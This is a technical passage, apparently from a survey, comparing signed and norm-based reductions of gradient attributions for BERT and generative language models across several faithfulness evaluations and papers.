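Taking absolute values can also reverse the result of a well-known check on explanations. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that replacing a trained model's weights with random ones should change the explanation. They did this to image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared each new heatmap with the original. A method whose heatmaps stay the same can't help anyone debug the model.

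After several layers had been randomized, the heatmaps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still looked like the original picture, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A small example shows why. Take three pixels with values 0, 1 and 5.

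| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient, trained model | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Product, trained model | 0 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Gradient, random model | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Product, random model | 0 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

Ranking the pixels by absolute value gives the order 3, 2, 1 for both models, because the pixel values appear in both sets of products and largely determine their sizes. Ranking by signed value gives 3, 1, 2 for the trained model and the reverse, 2, 1, 3, for the random model.

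*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects that the sanity checks used unsigned scores and cites a finding that integrated gradients passes when the signs are kept. It also cites evidence that the same method can pass or fail depending on the model and the task. The objection to unsigned scores is a fair criticism of the conclusions people drew from the heatmaps, but Adebayo and colleagues published the correlations both with and without absolute values.

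The check can detect a score that ignores the model, but passing it with signs is weak evidence that the signs are correct. A method that assigned signs at random would also pass, since its scores would never correlate with the original ones.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the check on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. They summed integrated gradients over the embedding dimensions and compared the scores by cosine similarity, which accounts for sign. After randomization, the median similarity to the original scores was close to zero, whether or not the method multiplied the gradients by the input. On images, explanations made with the multiplier kept much of their original structure. They conclude that explanations are more sensitive to the model's weights for text than for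 images, and attribute this to positive and negative values canceling in the sum. Cancellation is an advantage here, although it is usually an argument against the dot product.

The experiment can't distinguish the effect of using text from the effect of using signed scores. The image comparison mainly used a measure of visual structure, and when Kokhlikyan and colleagues used rank correlation on the images instead, it also fell to zero after they randomized the first layer. They didn't test an absolute value or a norm on text. A product norm would probably look more stable, because it grows with the length of the token's embedding, which doesn't change unless the embeddings are randomized. That stability would be a defect for the same reason as in the images, since embedding length alone would be the same in both models.

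### Signed and absolute averages in a dementia classifier

When researchers average a word's scores across a dataset to see how much it matters, signed and absolute averages measure different things. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied BERT models that detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. The main model reads the transcript and fills in a blank for the diagnosis. They scored each token with integrated gradients, using the predicted probability of dementia as the target for every transcript. A positive score therefore always means that the token pushed the prediction towards dementia, even when the speaker was healthy.

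They then averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences in 48 test transcripts and five training runs, once with signs and once without. The paper doesn't state how they combined the scores for the embedding dimensions into one number per token.

A word's signed mean m and absolute mean M also give the share of its total weight that points towards the target, which is (M + m)/(2M). The last column of the table lists this share.

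| Word | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Share of weight towards dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| okay | −0.518 | 0.578 | 5% |
| uh | −0.078 | 0.117 | 17% |
| curtains | −0.098 | 0.173 | 22% |
| cookies | 0.113 | 0.298 | 69% |
| reach | 0.254 | 0.337 | 88% |

"Okay" almost always pushed away from a dementia diagnosis. "Cookies" had the third-largest absolute mean of these words but pushed in both directions, and the standard deviation of its signed mean across training runs (0.19) was larger than the size of the mean itself. The signed mean alone would therefore understate how much the models responded to "cookies", while the absolute mean alone might make the word look like a consistent sign of dementia. Over all 163 words frequent enough to include, the signed means averaged −0.0015 and the absolute means 0.0724, so a typical word had some influence but no clear direction.

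Even the clearer signs may not be reliable. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also scored the same model with SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution by masking parts of the input. Of the 20 words with the most extreme signed means, 11 had the same sign under SHAP as under integrated gradients, about what chance would give. "Cookies" was positive under integrated gradients and negative under SHAP. Part of the disagreement may come from using only one training run for SHAP.

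They also masked the top fifth of the tokens in each transcript. The tokens ranked highest by positive score should be the evidence for dementia, so masking them should lower its predicted probability. The probability fell by only 0.006 for the main model, which is less than the variation between runs, and by 0.014 and 0.043 for two ordinary classifiers. Masking the tokens ranked highest by absolute score instead raised the probability, by 0.094 for the main model and by 0.132 and 0.221 for the others. The largest scores evidently belonged mostly to tokens that pushed away from dementia, as one might expect when half of the speakers were healthy. A doctor who saw the top absolute scores highlighted as "evidence of dementia" would mostly have seen evidence against it. The tests didn't mask randomly chosen tokens for comparison, so some of these shifts may come simply from masking a fifth of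 a transcript.

### A wrong sign or no sign

Proponents of signed scores argue that an unsigned score doesn't show whether a token pushes toward or against the prediction. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model classifies a review as negative when it praises the service but calls something "horrible garbage". Attention weights highlight both parts alike, so a reader would think that the praise contributed to the negative classification. Poerner and colleagues found the same problem with the L2 norm in their hybrid documents.

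The opposing argument is that a wrong sign does more damage than a missing one. It gives readers false information that looks precise. It also spoils the ranking, because a decisive token with the wrong sign comes last when tokens are sorted from highest to lowest. That would explain why the signed dot product did worse than chance on half of the RoBERTa datasets.

An unsigned score such as a norm won't mislead readers about direction if they take a high value to mean that the output is sensitive to the word. But highlighted words look like reasons for the prediction, and many readers will assume that they support it. On the transformers in the violation test, that assumption was wrong for the top token in 45 percent of cases with attention weights. The sign of gradient times input was wrong in 50 percent, so dropping the sign would hardly have helped those readers.

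A developer can also rank tokens by gradient without signs, then find the direction by masking each of the top few in turn and checking whether the target falls or rises. This takes one extra run of the model per masked token. On RoBERTa trained with masked text, the signs from masking single tokens were very informative. Ranking by the signed effect scored 171 on SST2, compared with 55 for its absolute value. On a model without that training, a mask in the middle of a sentence may itself disturb the output, so a small rise or fall doesn't establish the direction.

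## Whether the findings hold for generative language models

On BERT, the gradient norm beat the plain dot product on planted words and on most masking tests. But most people now want to explain models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, which read a prompt and predict the next token. These models have no fixed set of classes, so the user must choose a target from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. They also never learn to fill in masked words, so a masked prompt is unlike anything in their training data.

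One earlier complication does not arise for Llama and similar models. They encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares and add nothing to the token embedding, so in a dot product g·x, x is just the token's embedding.

### Why one word and not another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, dealt with the choice of target by explaining why a model preferred one next word to another, such as "has" to "have". Let g_w be a prompt token's gradient for the chosen word and g_f its gradient for the alternative. The gradient of the difference between the two outputs is g_w − g_f, and Yin and Neubig reduced it in two ways:

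‖g_w − g_f‖₁ and (g_w − g_f)·x

The L1 norm gives identical scores for "why 'has' and not 'have'?" and "why 'have' and not 'has'?", so it shows which prompt tokens affect the choice but not which word they favor. The dot product changes sign when the two words are swapped, and a positive score means that the token favors the chosen word.

The norm score also depends on whether the gradients are subtracted before or after taking the norm. Suppose g_w = (3, 4) and g_f = (4, 3). Both have an L1 norm of 7, so subtracting the norms gives 0, while the norm of the difference is 2. Yin and Neubig use the norm of the difference, so subtracting two ordinary gradient norms gives a different score from theirs. For the dot product, the two calculations always agree. If x = (1, 2), the separate scores are 11 and 10, which differ by 1, and the dot product of x with the difference vector (−1, 1) is also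 1.

### Rewriting the highest-scoring words

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) point out that earlier work on generative models, including Yin and Neubig's, mostly tested whether explanations were plausible. They used Yin and Neubig's code to test faithfulness, and compared the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the dot product.

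Their test replaces important words with fluent text. A second language model, the editor, learns to fill gaps in a sentence so that it fits a given label. The procedure for each sentence is:

1. Ask the model for a label and score every token.
2. Replace the top 10 percent of tokens with gaps.
3. Have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the model's second-choice label.
4. If the model's answer doesn't change, repeat with 20 percent, then 30, up to 50.

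The experiment covered two versions of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, one fine-tuned on each task and one general instruction-following version. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST-2) and whole film reviews (IMDB), and the topic of news articles (AG-News). Each task used 200 texts and three editors. The table gives the percentage of tokens replaced, averaged over the editors. Lower is better, because a better score should need fewer replacements to change a text's label. A text whose label never changes counts as 50%.

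| Score | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Fine-tuned: AG-News | Instruct: SST-2 | Instruct: IMDB | Instruct: AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of g | 33.5 | 30.6 | 44.0 | 41.2 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| L2 norm of g | 33.9 | 31.3 | 43.6 | 41.4 | 42.8 | 44.5 |
| Dot product | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| Random | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 43.1 |

The L1 and L2 norms never differ by more than 0.7 points, as we would expect if the two rank tokens almost identically in high dimensions.

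On the fine-tuned model, the norms clearly beat the dot product on both sets of film reviews. The gap is clearer in the share of labels the editors changed, because the percentages above can't exceed 50. On SST-2, the editors changed 68 percent of labels when they rewrote the tokens with the highest L1 norms, 32 percent when they rewrote tokens chosen by the dot product and 22 percent when they rewrote random tokens. The advice from BERT therefore holds for a generative model trained as a classifier.

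The findings don't hold for the instruction-following version. The norms did slightly better than the dot product on SST-2 and slightly worse on IMDB, and on AG-News no score beat choosing tokens at random. These differences are small for a sample of 200 texts. The choice of editor sometimes mattered more than the choice of score. With random tokens on IMDB, two of the editors changed 30 percent of the labels and the third changed 56 percent.

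Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution methods work less well on models without task-specific training. The test may also be less sensitive on these models, since the editor has to change the prediction of a model that learned what "positive" means from other data. In most cases, even the best method changed fewer than half of the labels. All three tasks are classification tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well the methods explain free text.

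### Deleting words damages text unevenly

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how strange the usual ways of removing tokens make the text. They counted a changed sentence as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99 percent of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of abnormal sentences for the instruction-following model on SST-2, averaged over removals of 10 to 50 percent of the tokens.

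| What happens to the top tokens | L1 norm | L2 norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor rewrites them (Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 21.9 | 83.8 |
| A mask token replaces them | 94.8 | 95.8 | 99.5 |

Replacing words with mask tokens makes nearly every sentence abnormal, whichever score chooses the words. But deleting the words that the dot product ranks highest produces abnormal text about four times as often as deleting those that the norms rank highest. The dot product could therefore do well on a deletion test because it breaks the sentence, even if it has not found the words that decide the output. For the fine-tuned model, at most 3.4 percent of sentences are abnormal after any of these changes, so deletion tests on fine-tuned classifiers are easier to trust.

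The newer comparisons on larger models set the embeddings of the chosen tokens to zero, rather than deleting the tokens or replacing them with mask tokens. The dot product estimates the effect of this change, so these comparisons ought to favor it.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation

A generative model computes the logit of a possible next token as the dot product of its final internal state and a vector stored for that token. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) pass this stored vector backwards through a simplified version of the network. This gives a vector t for each prompt token at the input, and the token's score is t·x. LTP is therefore a dot product in which t replaces the ordinary gradient.

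LTP's backward pass appears to follow AttnLRP's rules. It treats the normalizers as constants and divides the credit equally between attention weights and values, and between the two factors inside each feed-forward block. LTP also uses AttnLRP's treatment of softmax. The baselines don't include AttnLRP, so the results don't show whether LTP improves on it.

Jantsch and colleagues test the scores by zeroing the top-ranked tokens and measuring the probability of the correct next token (disruption, which should be low). They then zero all the other tokens instead and measure the same probability (recovery, which should be high). The total is recovery minus disruption. The table gives the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual sentences to complete (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews.

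| Score | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain gradient times input beats a random ranking only on SQuAD, and the plain gradient is close to random everywhere. On factual sentence completion with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, both scored below random (5.4 and 7.2 against 9.8), while LTP scored 31.0. These results agree with the GIM and AttnLRP experiments, in which correcting the gradient made the dot product work.

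The paper's description of the experiments doesn't specify how the two gradient baselines reduce their values to one score per token. Gradient times input probably used a dot product. Jantsch and colleagues checked how closely each method's scores add up to the target logit, which is a property of signed sums, and gradient times input had an average error of 1.01. If the error is a fraction of the logit, scores that add up to zero would have an error of exactly 1, and a plain dot product should come close to that in a network with many normalizers.

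The plain gradient baseline is harder to interpret because its scores are near random. A gradient norm should beat a random ranking on questions about a passage, and gradient baselines did so on this same model in other experiments. Summing the signed derivatives would produce near-random scores, so the "Gradient" row is not reliable evidence against norms.

LTP's lead is large but not universal. On film reviews with Llama 2, averaging the attention weights scored 31.9 against LTP's 26.3, although the paper's captions describe LTP as consistently the most faithful. The results also come from a single run.

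The repaired dot product's score depends on how LTP divides the credit. On film reviews, giving all the credit to the values and the matching factor in the feed-forward blocks scored 27.4. Giving it all to the parts that control what gets through, such as attention weights and gates, scored 6.5, and an equal split scored 38.3. The equal split is LTP's standard setting, but it scored 30.2 in the main comparison, so scores are comparable only within the same table.

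### Gradient norms on next-word prediction

Unlike LTP's baselines, the Semantic Scope in *Jacobian Scopes* has a clearly defined way of scoring each token, the L2 norm of the gradient of the next word's logit. Liu and colleagues compared it with gradient times input on six models and two tasks, predicting a passage's last word from distant context (LAMBADA) and translating German to English (IWSLT). They set the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens to zero and combined the resulting changes in the log probability of the correct word, so a more negative figure is better.

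| Model | LAMBADA: random | LAMBADA: gradient times input | LAMBADA: L2 norm | IWSLT: random | IWSLT: gradient times input | IWSLT: L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.06 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −0.19 | −0.77 | −0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −0.25 | −1.35 | −1.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −0.20 | −1.11 | −1.01 |
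| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.30 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −0.18 | −1.17 | −1.06 |

The norm and gradient times input each win six of the twelve comparisons. The norm does slightly better on Llama, gradient times input does better on Qwen, and the winner on Gemma depends on the task. The gaps are at most 0.11, and both scores beat a random choice by at least 0.5 in every comparison. The paper's main text describes gradient times input as an elementwise product but doesn't specify how that product is reduced to one score per token, so we can't tell from the table whether the gradient times input results use a norm or a sum.

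The norm did well on Llama but ranked the verb's subject no better than chance in the verb-agreement test. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests measure different things. The last few words of a prompt probably affect almost any next-word prediction, so a score that ranks them highest will do well when researchers zero its top tokens but badly when only the subject counts as correct.

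Liu and colleagues' other two scores are also gradient norms, but they don't need a chosen word. The Fisher Scope explains the whole output distribution, and the Temperature Scope explains how confident the model is. The model's final internal state can be written as a length β times a direction ŷ. The logits are then β times values that depend only on the direction, so a larger β makes the distribution sharper. The Temperature Scope is the L2 norm of the gradient of β.

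For a general vocabulary, the link to uncertainty is

dH/dβ = −β V

where H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its spread, and V is the variance of the logits after division by β. If the direction stays fixed, the gradient of the entropy is the gradient of β times −βV. This factor is the same for every token, so the norm ranks tokens by their effect on uncertainty as well. But the factor is negative, so a token that raises β lowers the entropy. The norm doesn't show whether a particular token made the model more or less certain, which a user would probably want to know.

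The best of the three scopes significantly beat the best other method in 10 of the 12 settings, though Liu and colleagues had three attempts per setting and the established gradient methods had two. Still, the scores that ignore the correct word surprisingly do as well as those that use it, even though the test measures that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole distribution are also those the model's likely predictions depend on.

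Norms have another weakness in these models. The Temperature Scope gave high scores to the earliest tokens in a prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attention sink, the tendency of language models to attend to the first few tokens whatever they contain.

### A high average score can look like a faithful one

A newer test, soft sufficiency, removes text at random according to the scores, as Zhao and Aletras's measure does, but it drops whole tokens. It needs scores between 0 and 1 and keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score. If P is the original output distribution, P′ the one after this random removal and P₀ the one with every embedding set to zero,

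soft sufficiency = max(0, H(P, P₀) − H(P, P′)) / H(P, P₀)

where H is here the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. A companion test, soft comprehensiveness, removes tokens with the same probabilities and divides the resulting distance by H(P, P₀).

Huang and Chan (2026) noticed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text and so disturbs the output less. They measured this on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

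| Score | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came close to first place because they kept four times as many words as the gradient scores.

Reducing gradients to one score per token can cause the same distortion. Suppose a ten-token prompt has dot products of 2, −1 and eight zeros. A common way to rescale these to between 0 and 1 is to subtract the minimum and divide by the range. This gives 1, 0 and eight values of 0.33, so the test keeps 3.7 tokens on average, most of them irrelevant. Taking absolute values and dividing by the largest instead gives 1, 0.5 and eight zeros, so the test keeps 1.5 tokens on average. The two versions would get different results partly because one keeps more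 than twice as much text.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed number π. In the example, an α of about 2.5 lowers the eight values from 0.33 to 0.06, and both versions then keep 1.5 tokens. The test now compares which tokens each version keeps. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarize the results as the area under the curve.

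After the correction, random scores had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. On Llama, the gradient scored 0.500 and gradient times input 0.504, against 0.427 for random. The gradient methods did less well on soft comprehensiveness. On Mistral, random scores averaged 0.499, slightly above gradient times input at 0.493 and the gradient at 0.490.

The paper also introduces Grad-ELLM, which had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both models. For each attention layer, it takes the dot product of a token's value vector with the gradient of the next token's logit at that layer's output, weighted by how closely the token's key matches the query. Positive and negative dimensions can cancel in the dot product, but the method then sets negative results to zero, so it can't mark a token as opposing the prediction. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers for each dataset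 and model using the same measures they report, but mostly left the other methods at their default settings, which may account for some of Grad-ELLM's lead.

### Long answers and long messages

A generative model's answer has many tokens, and each has its own gradient with respect to a given prompt token. The log probability of the answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so for dot products

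g⁽¹⁾·x + … + g⁽ᵀ⁾·x = (g⁽¹⁾ + … + g⁽ᵀ⁾)·x

where T is the length of the answer. A single backward pass from the total log probability therefore gives the same result as adding up the scores for every step. Norms don't have this property. If a prompt token's gradients for two output tokens are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the two norms add up to 2, but the norm of the summed gradient is 0. Adding the norms shows that the prompt token affects individual words of the answer, while the norm of the sum shows that its effects on the probability of the whole answer cancel. Adding the norms also takes one backward pass per output token.

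A similar choice arises when developers score whole blocks of text, for example to weight the links between agents as *GBC* does. Suppose one agent sends a 200-token message in which every token has a gradient norm of 0.1, and another sends 10 tokens with norms of 1. Summing the norms ranks the long message higher, at 20 versus 10, while averaging them ranks the short one higher, at 1 versus 0.1. Sums of signed scores don't necessarily grow with length, but they can be near zero for a message with strong evidence on both sides.

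### What the software returns by default

Developers who use a library often don't choose a reduction. Captum's Saliency, for example, returns absolute values by default, so summing its output over the embedding dimensions gives an L1 norm, while the same line of code gives a dot product for gradient times input.

Huang and Chan ran their baselines in Inseq, a library for explaining text generation, mostly with its default settings. Their paper doesn't name the reduction, but the results suggest a norm. On biographies written by Mistral, gradient times input and the plain gradient had soft comprehensiveness of 0.482 and 0.481, while every other method, including random scores, was between 0.578 and 0.765. Two scores are unlikely to agree that closely unless they rank the tokens almost identically. The norm of the product would do that if the embeddings had similar lengths, but a dot product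 normally wouldn't. "Input×Gradient" in that table is therefore probably a different score from the one with the same name in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment, which is g·x.

A user can identify the reduction from a single prompt. Negative scores indicate a signed sum or mean. If there are none, they can compute g and x for two tokens and compare the ratio of the reported scores with the ratio from each formula. For tokens A and B in the three-token example, the ratio is 2.0 for the L1 norm, 2.25 for the L2 norm, 1.57 for the product norm and 0.25 for the absolute dot product. Dividing all the scores by their total, which many tools do before drawing a heatmap, leaves these ratios unchanged.
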